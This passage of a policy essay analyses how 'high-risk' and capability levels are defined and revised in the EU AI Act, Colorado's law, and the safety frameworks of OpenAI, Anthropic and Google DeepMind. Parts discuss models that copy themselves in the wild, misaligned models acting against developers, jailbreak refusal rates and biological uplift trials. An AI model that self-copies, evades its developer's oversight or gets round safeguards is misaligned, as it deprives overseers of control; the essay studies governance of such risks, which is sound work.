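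The harder case is a chatbot advertised for "all your office work", with no mention of hiring. Almost any capable chatbot can rank CVs, and providers can easily foresee that someone will ask it to. Read strictly, the draft would make many general-purpose assistants high-risk unless their providers wrote careful exclusions. That reading also fits somewhat awkwardly with the Act's definitions, which distinguish intended use from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". If a provider has really excluded a use, that use shouldn't count as intended just because people will foreseeably ignore the exclusion. Officials can avoid this result by using foreseeability only to interpret a provider's silence or mixed messages, and the final version would be clearer if it stated that limit.

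(The Act has a separate category of "systemic risk" for general-purpose models, which depends on their capabilities and not on this list.)

The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission was supposed to publish them by February 2, 2026, but did not release the draft until May 19. Consultation closed on July 23, and the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

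The Commission also says that it may update its examples over time. If a later edition moved the reformatter into the high-risk category, the application of Article 6 would change while its wording stayed the same. The meaning of "high-risk" would have drifted, but people could compare the new dated document with the old one.

### Who can change the list

The Commission reviews the uses in Annex III every year. It can add or modify uses by a delegated act, which doesn't go through the full legislative process. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block the change by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. They can also take this power away from the Commission.

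A new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, so adding a ninth area would require new legislation. The use must also pose a risk at least equivalent to that of the systems already in the annex. Article 7 lists eleven criteria for judging this, including how widely people use the system, how much they depend on its output, whether they can reverse the outcome and how large the benefits are. Because the criteria have no assigned weights, two officials could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether its risk was equivalent, just as they could with probability and severity.

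The test for removing a use is different. The system must no longer pose "any significant risks", and the removal must not reduce the overall level of protection. Suppose the Commission could score risk, that every listed use scored between 10 and 50, and that a risk became significant at 4. An unlisted use with a score of 7 would be too mild to add. But if better technology reduced a listed use's score from 10 to 7, that use would be too risky to remove. The two uses would be equally risky, but only the second would be classed as high-risk, because it was already on the list.

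Because a use that scores 7 is now on the list, the Commission might then argue that the unlisted use had become equivalent to a listed one and add it after all. Article 7 doesn't specify whether the comparison is with the mildest listed use, a typical one or all of them. So people who classify individual systems can use the list without choosing a comparison class, but the people who amend it still have to choose one.

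The Commission can also change the four conditions for the exception. It may add or modify a condition if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some systems in Annex III pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. The Act therefore sets a rule, though a vague one, for the evidence needed to change the conditions, whereas a provider using the exception has to describe its system's task but doesn't have to measure harm.

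### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026. It did not change the wording of Annex III, the exception in Article 6(3) or the tests for changing the list. The ranker and the reformatter are therefore classified as before.

The amendment changed the criterion mainly by redefining "safety component". The European Parliament and Council wrote in the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. They added the explanation of a safety function, the rule that excluded the screen dimmer, and that rule's qualification for dangerous failures. They also specified that a product doesn't count under the criterion if it needs an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

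Most of this concerns the product route, but the new definition also affects one area of the use route. Annex III covers AI in road traffic, water supply and other critical infrastructure only when the system is a safety component. A program that only lowers a waterworks' electricity bill therefore isn't covered unless its failure would endanger people.

The amendment moved the machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where few of the AI Act's provisions apply directly. An AI safety component in an industrial robot can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but most of its maker's corresponding duties will come from the machinery law. The Commission must add those duties to that law, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

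For everyone else, the most noticeable change was the delay. The rules for uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and now apply from December 2, 2027. Those for products moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission's missed deadline for the guidelines was also a major reason, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, which reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

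The new dates also matter because systems already on the market have a grace period. If the company launches its ranker in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't apply until the design changes significantly. If a competitor launches an identical ranker in January 2028, the rules apply immediately, even though both rankers fit the description in Annex III. The grace period also covers new copies of the older ranker, because it depends on when the first copy went on the market. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.

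The grace period also gives the company a reason to describe every update as insignificant. Software can change a great deal through many small updates, and the regulation doesn't specify whether to judge each one separately or compare the latest version with the original. Comparing with the original makes more sense, because otherwise a company could replace the entire program without any single update counting as significant.

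### Does the list track risk?

The EU's categories can be criticised because, as Koessler and colleagues observe, they aren't defined by the likelihood and severity of harm. A program that ranks job applicants would still be high-risk if it made hiring fairer than it was under human recruiters. A program that reformats applications could remain exempt because its intended task is narrow, even if it garbled foreign qualifications and caused recruiters to overlook the people who held them. In the Commission's draft, an online platform that ranks self-employed workers for customers is high-risk, apparently even if it is tiny, but a program that sets car insurance premiums for ten million drivers isn't.

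In terms of the earlier formula, the list replaces "risk(x) ≥ s(c)" with something like this:

"x is high-risk" is true when the intended use of x is on the list and no exception applies.

The new condition includes neither the degree of risk nor the standard. "High-risk" here is closer to the name of a legal category than to an ordinary use of "high", so the label doesn't imply that a particular ranking program is more dangerous than a particular unlisted program. The degree of risk mattered when legislators chose the uses, and it matters again when the Commission amends them.

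One argument for a closed list is that the alternative needs evidence that often doesn't exist yet. Discrimination by a hiring program may show up only after it has scored thousands of people. The high-risk duties are partly meant to produce such evidence, so requiring it before imposing them would be circular. A list also lets providers look up their product's use before writing any code and get the same answer anywhere in the EU.

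The list is also less prone to the drift described earlier. Recruitment would stay in Annex III even if every hiring program became ten times as harmful. A company can't avoid the high-risk label by estimating that its system's risk is low, although it can still try to describe the system's purpose in a way that keeps it off the list.

These are good reasons to presume that a new ranker is high-risk, but weaker reasons to ignore its record later. A provider with ten years of excellent results can't use them to claim the exception, because the four conditions concern the system's task, not its performance. It would have to persuade the Commission to remove the use from Annex III, which would also exempt its worst competitors from the high-risk rules. An exception based on performance would solve this problem but bring back disputes about how to measure harm and how much is acceptable.

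### Colorado's version

Colorado's 2024 law also used a list, but it listed decisions instead of uses. The ranker would have been high-risk because it was a substantial factor in hiring decisions, and the reformatter probably would not have been.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a recruitment tool with little influence on decisions has to claim an exception, document its reasons and register the tool. Colorado's law made influence part of its definition of high-risk, so a tool that wasn't a substantial factor in a decision was never high-risk.

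That definition never took effect, and the act that replaced it won't require Colorado's officials to decide what "high" means. But they will still have to decide whether a program materially influences a decision, for example when it sorts applicants by years of experience and recruiters stop reading after the first page.

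## "High", "Critical" and safety levels: what successive company frameworks changed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety frameworks while keeping the names of their levels, so someone who learned in 2023 what OpenAI meant by "High" would misunderstand the word today. An AI company can make such changes as soon as its own leaders agree, whereas Colorado's officials could not change their definition of "high-risk" until both chambers had voted and the governor had signed.

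*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists an intention to update the policies periodically among their shared features, so a revision isn't suspicious in itself. But a new version can change what puts a model at a level, how the company determines that a model has reached it, or what the company must do next. Some of these changes can make a policy stricter while others make it looser.

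### OpenAI's two versions

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It defined four levels of risk, from low to critical, for each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

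Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has three "tracked" categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they played no part in how it applied the framework. That is mostly right. The 2023 release rule mentioned "medium" only as the highest grade a model could have and still be released, so the boundary that mattered was the one between medium and high. Dropping the lower levels also removed a numerical example from the cybersecurity category, where "medium" had covered a model that made attackers much more efficient, for example through a more than twofold time saving.

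The cybersecurity definitions changed as follows. In them, an exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw in it, and a hardened target is a well-defended one.

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Develops proofs of concept for "high-value exploits against hardened targets" without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the use of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
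| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "across all software projects", or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a general goal |

In its 2025 definition of the Critical level, OpenAI changed "all" to "many". A model would have failed the first half of the old definition if a single program resisted all its attacks, but it can meet the new one despite plenty of failures. The level is therefore easier to reach, which is stricter for the company. *Path to Astra* (2026) uses the 2025 wording to rate OpenAI's model Astra as Critical, partly because Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which is far short of the old requirement of all software projects.

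The change at the High level is harder to judge. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, welcomed the new structure as clearer but objected that the High threshold for cybersecurity "sounds pretty vague" and requires automation, when models might "massively boost" human hackers first. However, the word "including" in the threshold could mean that automation is only one example of how a model might remove a bottleneck. Suppose a model makes skilled hackers ten times as productive but can't complete an attack alone. A reviewer could rate it High only by treating automation as an example rather than a requirement.

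In December 2025, OpenAI explained the High level in different words without issuing a new version of its framework. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* listed two ways for a model to be High, one of which was the ability to develop working remote "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Version 2 mentions zero-days in its definition of Critical but not in its definition of High. A reviewer who relied on the explanation might therefore require more capability before rating a model High than the framework does. Like the European Commission's guidelines on Article 6, the explanation can change how people apply a definition without changing the definition itself.

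### The same abilities under both texts

One way to compare two versions is to apply both to the same model. The next table does this for five hypothetical models, each rated only on the ability described.

| Ability | 2023 level | 2025 level |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, but not in all software | High | Critical |
| Enables people with no training to make a known biological weapon | Critical | High |
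| Enables an expert to develop a new but fairly mild biological threat | High | Below High |
| Survives and copies itself in the wild with minimal instruction | Critical | No level |
| Persuades people as effectively as a "country-wide change agent" | High | No level |

Under version 2, the first model moves up and the other four move down or out, so the revision did not raise or lower the threshold uniformly.

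The second row follows from a new principle. In version 2, High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical ones present a meaningful risk of a "qualitatively new threat vector". A known weapon is an existing threat by definition, so a model that helps people make one is High, however many people it helps. The levels therefore no longer simply rank models by risk. Suppose one model raises the expected deaths from known weapons by 10,000 a year, and another creates a 1% yearly chance of a new kind of attack that would kill 10,000, which is 100 expected deaths a year. The first could be High and the second Critical, although the first would do a hundred times the expected harm. OpenAI might reply that society has some defences against known threats and none against new ones, but the expected deaths should already reflect that difference.

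In the third row, OpenAI removed a criterion about the creation of weak new threats. In 2023, it had justified the criterion by calling the creation of such a threat a "leading indicator" of catastrophic ones. The second version's change log lists twelve key changes and gives reasons for several, but it omits both this removal and the change from "all" to "many" in cybersecurity.

OpenAI made self-copying, in the fourth row, one of five "research categories", which it studies without assigning levels. It said its account of how a self-copying model would cause severe harm was not yet mature enough for close tracking. If OpenAI finds the ability in a model, it plans to make self-copying a tracked category, so it would be defining High when it already had a model to apply the definition to. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies to set thresholds in advance to prevent that.

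### From grading risk to grading capability

The 2023 framework allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its score after safeguards was "medium" or below, and to keep developing it only if that score was "high" or below. Version 2 allows OpenAI to release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development as well.

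OpenAI's 2023 rule against releasing "high" models and its version 2 rule permitting the release of "High" models could both allow the same model to be released with the same protections. The 2023 rule applied to a model's score with safeguards in place, whereas "High" in version 2 refers to the model's underlying ability. Suppose a model could guide a novice through making a known weapon, but OpenAI trains it to refuse. In 2023, evaluators would have tested it with and without safeguards. It might have scored "high" without them and "medium" with them, and OpenAI could have released it. Under version 2, evaluators try to measure the ability itself, using a version of the model that almost never refuses. The model is rated High regardless of its safeguards, and OpenAI can release it if those safeguards are good enough.

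So the criterion changed from a degree of risk, which safeguards could lower, to a degree of capability, which they can't. This makes the label more stable, and a reader who learns that a model is High now knows something about what it could do if its safeguards failed.

OpenAI also changed the evidence it requires that safeguards work. It later called its original method, repeating the capability tests on the protected model, "flawed". Its change log doesn't explain the flaw, but a model might refuse every question on a test and still comply with a persistent attacker's requests. Staff now have to identify how severe harm could occur, choose safeguards against each possibility, and set a method and an "efficacy threshold" for measuring each safeguard. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or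 a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

That is a better procedure than a repeated test, but its verdict is less definite. In 2023, safeguards had to bring the model down to a publicly defined level. Now they have to be sufficient, but the framework doesn't define "sufficient". Its appendix gives examples of safeguards and ways to test them, with a warning not to treat the list as a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because these sections don't specify the required level of assurance.

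OpenAI also changed when it must test its models. In the first version, it promised tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled. Version 2 requires tests before any covered release, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model might pose a severe risk by then. It also covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally, if they represent a "substantial increase" in capability. Tests during development now depend on a forecast of risk, whereas the doubling rule applied even if nobody had judged the model dangerous.

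### Why persuasion disappeared

In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model was low-risk for persuasion if it was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and medium-risk if it matched a typical opinion piece. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest", which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

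Version 2 tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021, for instance) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that it would handle persuasion through its rules on how models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations into misuse. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the new version, presents this as part of sharpening the categories.

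*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, calls OpenAI's argument for not tracking persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". It accepts that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response, but denies that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. The objection is strong on severity, since Version 2 requires only a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm, and a weapon for controlling nation-states would seem to qualify. OpenAI has a better case on the last criterion, because propaganda usually works slowly and people can answer it. If that is the reason, the criterion excludes all gradual harms, however large.

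When a framework removes a category, no level of that capability can make a model "High", whereas moving the threshold would still leave some level that does. Persuasion is no longer a category, so a model could become a hundred times as persuasive as any human without being rated High for it.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the EU. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of the company's approach, it covers "harmful manipulation". The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader who sees the phrase in an OpenAI report needs to check which framework the report was written under.

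### "Meaningful", "significant" and "sufficiently minimize"

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Risk also depends on probability, for which the framework relies on unquantified terms. High capabilities "significantly" increase a risk, Critical ones present a "meaningful" risk, and the biological definition of High requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the novice could have got without the model.

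Suppose that one in 1,000 novices who try to make a certain weapon succeeds without the model, and three in 1,000 succeed with it. Tripling the success rate makes the model's help sound meaningful, but 997 in 1,000 novices still fail with it. The model adds 0.2 expected successes a year if 100 novices try annually, and 200 if 100,000 try. A test of the model can estimate the two success rates but not how many people will try, so reviewers with identical test results may still disagree about whether the help is meaningful.

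"Meaningful" is also ambiguous. It may work like "wet", so that any real help counts, or like "tall", so that the help must be large compared with something. The first reading would make many chatbots High, because a good chemistry tutor is also some help with dangerous chemistry. The second needs a comparison class. OpenAI supplies part of one by comparing the novice with someone who has the tools of 2021, but this sets only the baseline, not how large the increase must be.

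"Sufficiently minimize" is the strangest of these phrases because it combines two kinds of standard. To minimise a risk is to make it as small as possible, which is a maximum standard like "straight" or "full", but "sufficiently" makes it relative, since the risk need only be small enough for some purpose. In practice the phrase means "reduce to an acceptable level", which sets a second, easily overlooked threshold for how much risk may remain after safeguards. OpenAI spends several paragraphs on how capable a model must be to count as High, but whether it releases the model depends on this second threshold.

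OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The company concluded that Astra's safeguards, of which refusal was only one, sufficiently minimised the risk. Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether 85% would have been enough, or whether 91.5% will be enough next year. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). Other safeguards, such as banning accounts, exist partly to prevent repeated attempts, so readers can infer little from the refusal rate alone about the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place.

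Qualifiers such as "meaningful" avoid false precision. If nobody can estimate the yearly probability of a biological attack to within a factor of ten, a precise limit on it would be mostly for show. Qualifiers also let reviewers respond to things the drafters didn't foresee. Both points are fair, but they don't explain why the framework omits the efficacy thresholds. OpenAI's staff are supposed to set one for every safeguard, so the company will have a figure or a description for each and could print it beside "sufficiently".

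OpenAI's thresholds were clearer when they compared models with something familiar. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. This gives people a shared standard, even if they disagree about how good such an engineer is.

### The update OpenAI promised

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework did not specify the safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical models when it published it, and expected to update the framework again before it had one. Until it specified those safeguards, it would halt further development of any model that reached Critical.

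OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that the Astra model might be Critical. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, required its strictest security for work on Astra, and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. The company said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to "evolve" the framework, but gave no date.

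Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the 2025 wording and judged it safe enough to release. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned work on "a framework to codify these practices" (structured safety arguments for training runs) but did not say whether that framework would be the promised revision. OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026.

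The new safeguards may well be stricter than anything OpenAI would have written down in 2025. But they are scattered through blog posts, and OpenAI designed them with a particular model in mind. Readers can't learn from the framework what "Critical" will require of the next model. They can only look at what OpenAI did for Astra and guess that it will do something similar.

### Anthropic's levels

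Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, are based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, used the levels to classify models. A model was ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4.

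Version 2.0, in October 2024, split this idea into capability thresholds, which specified what a model could do, and ASL standards, which specified how Anthropic must protect it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 protections. "ASL-3" had originally named a criterion, but now it named the safeguards required when a model met one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, accordingly describes ASL standards as "a set of technical and operational" measures.

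OpenAI made almost the same separation six months later, but it kept "High" for what a model can do, whereas Anthropic kept "ASL-3" for the safeguards applied to it. The two labels are therefore not equivalent, because a cautious company can apply ASL-3 protections to a model that may not need them. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it could not rule out that its new model had reached the capability threshold.

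Anthropic defined the higher levels in stages. Version 2.1, in March 2025, filled gaps in the criteria. It added a second weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. It also split the AI research threshold into two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Version 2.2, two months later, narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement by removing sophisticated insiders, such as some employees with access to the systems that handle a model, from the list of attackers that the security had to withstand. Eight days later, Anthropic put ASL-3 protections into use for the first time.

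Anthropic kept the level's name and criterion but required protections against fewer threats. This is about the clearest case of weakening in these frameworks, although a small one. Anthropic could argue that almost no company can stop a determined insider, so it had promised something it couldn't deliver. But it should have found that out before the level was about to apply.

### Plans and recommendations

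The largest rewrite came in February 2026. Anthropic had summed up its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It opens with a section of industry recommendations, then covers a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for Anthropic's safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. The safety levels, which were central to the earlier policy, are now in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs".

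Separating Anthropic's plans from its recommendations changes what the policy requires of the company, even where the definition of a dangerous capability stays the same. If a strong safeguard is part of Anthropic's plans, the policy calls for the company to apply it to a model with that capability. If the safeguard appears only among the recommendations for all developers, Anthropic can release the model without it and still comply with its own policy. Readers are therefore more likely to mistake a recommendation for a promise than they were under the old layout.

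Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had taught it the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new version was meant to reinforce what had worked and to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. This rationale has some merit, since a company that can't meet a demanding standard alone has a reason to say so openly. Otherwise it might keep the promise on paper while interpreting it more and more loosely, and such drift is harder to detect than a revision.

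The goals in the roadmap are easier to check than a phrase such as "acceptable levels". In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. But the goals concern Anthropic's activity, so the company could meet all of them while its models grew more dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

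Later versions have mostly kept this structure. Version 3.2, from the same month, strengthened oversight by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors. The trust may now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the company's choice of reviewers needs its approval. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, 2026, still puts the industry recommendations first and the notes on ASLs in an appendix.

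### Google DeepMind's change of yardstick

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, a model reached one of the cybersecurity levels if it could significantly assist with high-impact attacks and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. Version 3, from September 2025, replaced the tenfold cost reduction with a requirement that the model's help with such attacks be enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

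Google DeepMind's new criterion is closer to what people care about because it addresses the risk itself, while the old one used cost savings as a proxy. A twofold saving on a popular attack might do far more damage than a tenfold saving on one that nobody wants to carry out. But the old criterion was easier to check because it included a number. An evaluator could estimate how much an attack would cost with and without the model, and compare a fall from $100,000 to $10,000 with the written threshold. The new criterion has no number. To apply it, the evaluator also has to estimate how many more attacks would follow and how bad they would be, then decide what counts as "severe".

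Version 3 also added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. Two leading developers thus disagreed about whether much the same danger belonged in a framework for severe risks. Their disagreement makes it unlikely that OpenAI's criteria required it to drop persuasion.

### Did the companies weaken their frameworks?

Disagreement over whether OpenAI weakened its framework comes partly from looking at different parts of a level. OpenAI's defenders can point to the Critical level in cybersecurity, which now covers more models, and to the more thorough examination of safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also credits version 2 with prominently addressing the danger of a misaligned model acting against its developer's wishes inside the company, which the first version barely mentioned. The same post still calls the document "totally inadequate",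 especially on misalignment. These opinions are compatible, because a framework can become better organised and cover more while committing the company to less.

OpenAI said it rewrote the framework because its models were improving more often, which called for faster tests, and because it had learned from a year of experience. Its main reason was that it thought it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm, so safeguards would soon matter more. A critic could object that the rule for High models had not constrained OpenAI while all its models were too weak to be High, and that OpenAI rewrote the rule shortly before it expected the rule to constrain it.

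However, revising a framework early is better than revising it just before it applies. Version 2 came out when OpenAI believed that none of its models could pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. Outsiders had months to read and object to the new text before the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, in February 2026, compared with eight days for Anthropic's change to ASL-3 security.

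Judging by the texts alone, the charge of shifting standards is strongest where a company replaced something checkable with its own judgement. OpenAI replaced its rule that a released model must score "medium" or below with a rule that its safeguards must be sufficient, and Anthropic turned some of its earlier promises into advice for the industry. The charge is weakest where a company only redrew its categories, because the old ones were guesses and OpenAI had said so. The removal of persuasion falls in between. OpenAI announced the decision and gave a reason, but the reason was weak, and it could have kept the category for research with little downside, as it did with nuclear weapons.

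A company may do more than its framework requires, as OpenAI seems to have done when it paused training in August 2026, or it may do less, so the changes to the frameworks don't show whether the companies became less careful in practice. When a framework requires only "sufficient" safeguards, it is also hard to tell whether a company has done more or less than required.

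## "Reached" and "cannot rule out": the evidence needed to declare a level

A company can place more or fewer models at a level without changing the level's definition, by changing how much evidence it requires. The housing office may have done this between its two reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied a level's safeguards to some of their most capable models without proof that the models needed them.

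### Four verdicts

Reviewers may find that a system reaches a level, that it does not, or that they cannot rule out that it does. The last finding means their evidence does not settle whether the system reaches the level. Reviewers may also decide to treat the system as reaching the level when choosing safeguards, even if they think it probably falls short.

Suppose a level covers any model that can guide a novice through making a known weapon, and completed tests suggest a 20% chance that a new model can do this. The table applies four evidence rules to this model, with example percentages.

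| Evidence rule | Chance needed | Does the model get the level? |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the level only if the evidence shows that the model reaches it | 95% | No |
| Declare it if the model probably reaches it | Over 50% | No |
| Declare it if safeguards would cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent (here they cost a tenth of the harm from an unprotected model) | Over 10% | Yes |
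| Declare it unless the evidence rules it out | 5% | Yes |

A company that switched from the first rule to the last would move this model up a level, even though the criterion, the model and the test results had not changed.

The phrase "does not reach the level" can hide the difference. Under the first rule, the company would record the same verdict for this model as for one that testers had proved harmless. If the company cleared ten models like this one, and the chances were independent, there would be an 89% chance that at least one could guide a novice (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89).

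"Cannot rule out" also needs a cut-off. Nobody can rule out anything completely, so a reviewer who took the words literally would put every model at every level.

### Anthropic's burden of proof

Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a rule like the last one in the table. To keep a model under its ordinary protections, ASL-2, the company had to show that the model was far enough below the capability threshold. It had to map the likely ways of misusing the model, test it without its safety training and allow for improvements that outsiders might soon be able to make. If it could not show that the model was far enough below, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. A model below the threshold, but not far enough below, could therefore get the stronger ASL-3 protections.

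This produces two cut-offs, which are easy to confuse. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter writing for the company explains that its staff use "yellow line" for the test score beyond which they can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, and "red line" for the capability threshold itself. The commenter was replying to a critic who thought an Anthropic report had mistaken one for the other.

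Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections but began preparing them because it thought its next models might, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, but it applied them as a precaution. It ruled out the need for anything stronger. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed under ASL-2, according to the two models' system card, which reports their test results.

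The new protections included programs that scan conversations for help with weapons, and limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model, so a thief would need longer to copy it. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

A footnote in Anthropic's policy had warned that there might be "a substantial period" in which the company was unable to rule out the risk "to our satisfaction". The last three words allow the standard of evidence to change without an edit to the policy. If Anthropic's staff became satisfied with weaker evidence, fewer models would get ASL-3 protections.

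### The zone of ambiguity

By February 2026 Anthropic was in that period. It reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

A test stops being useful when it is so easy that every model passes. Suppose each of 100 models has a 20% chance of being able to guide a novice, and every model with the ability passes a written test, as do half of those without it. About 20 models with the ability pass and so do about 40 without it, so a pass raises the chance that a model has the ability from 20% to about 33%, while a fail rules it out. If models then get so good at written tests that all 100 pass, a pass leaves the chance at 20%, and testers call the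 test saturated.

A better test is to put novices in a real laboratory and see whether AI helps them. Anthropic had supported "an extensive wet-lab trial" of this kind. It did not name the trial, but its description fits one that appeared six days earlier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little or no laboratory experience through 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Without human guidance, both groups tried to grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and complete two supporting tasks.

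Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It also got further through the procedures, doing better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

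The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

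With that interval, someone who has to show that AI helps novices can't do so, because AI may have hindered them, and someone who has to rule out substantial help can't do that either, because AI may have more than doubled their chances. A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but even an exact figure of 1.4 would not settle whether the help was "significant", because the word is vague.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by contrast, reports that in tests on computers, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although it made little difference on a set of long-form virology questions. Anthropic's threshold concerned making and using weapons, which takes laboratory work, so the wet-lab trial is closer to the criterion, though it is much slower than testing on computers.

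Its results could not have helped Anthropic decide about Opus 4, because the first session took place a month after the model's release. Companies had released stronger models by the time the paper came out in February 2026. If the trial had found a large benefit, the finding would still have been useful, since a stronger model would probably help novices at least as much. But a company that wants to rule out a danger needs a finding of little or no benefit, and that is little evidence about the next model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models.

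### OpenAI's verdicts before Astra

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each of its automated tests, a score that suggests a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. Under the framework, the group may find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. The framework doesn't present these as the only options, and OpenAI has often used a fourth, treating the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

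| Date | Model | Level | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology | Treat as reached |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | High, biology | Treat as reached |
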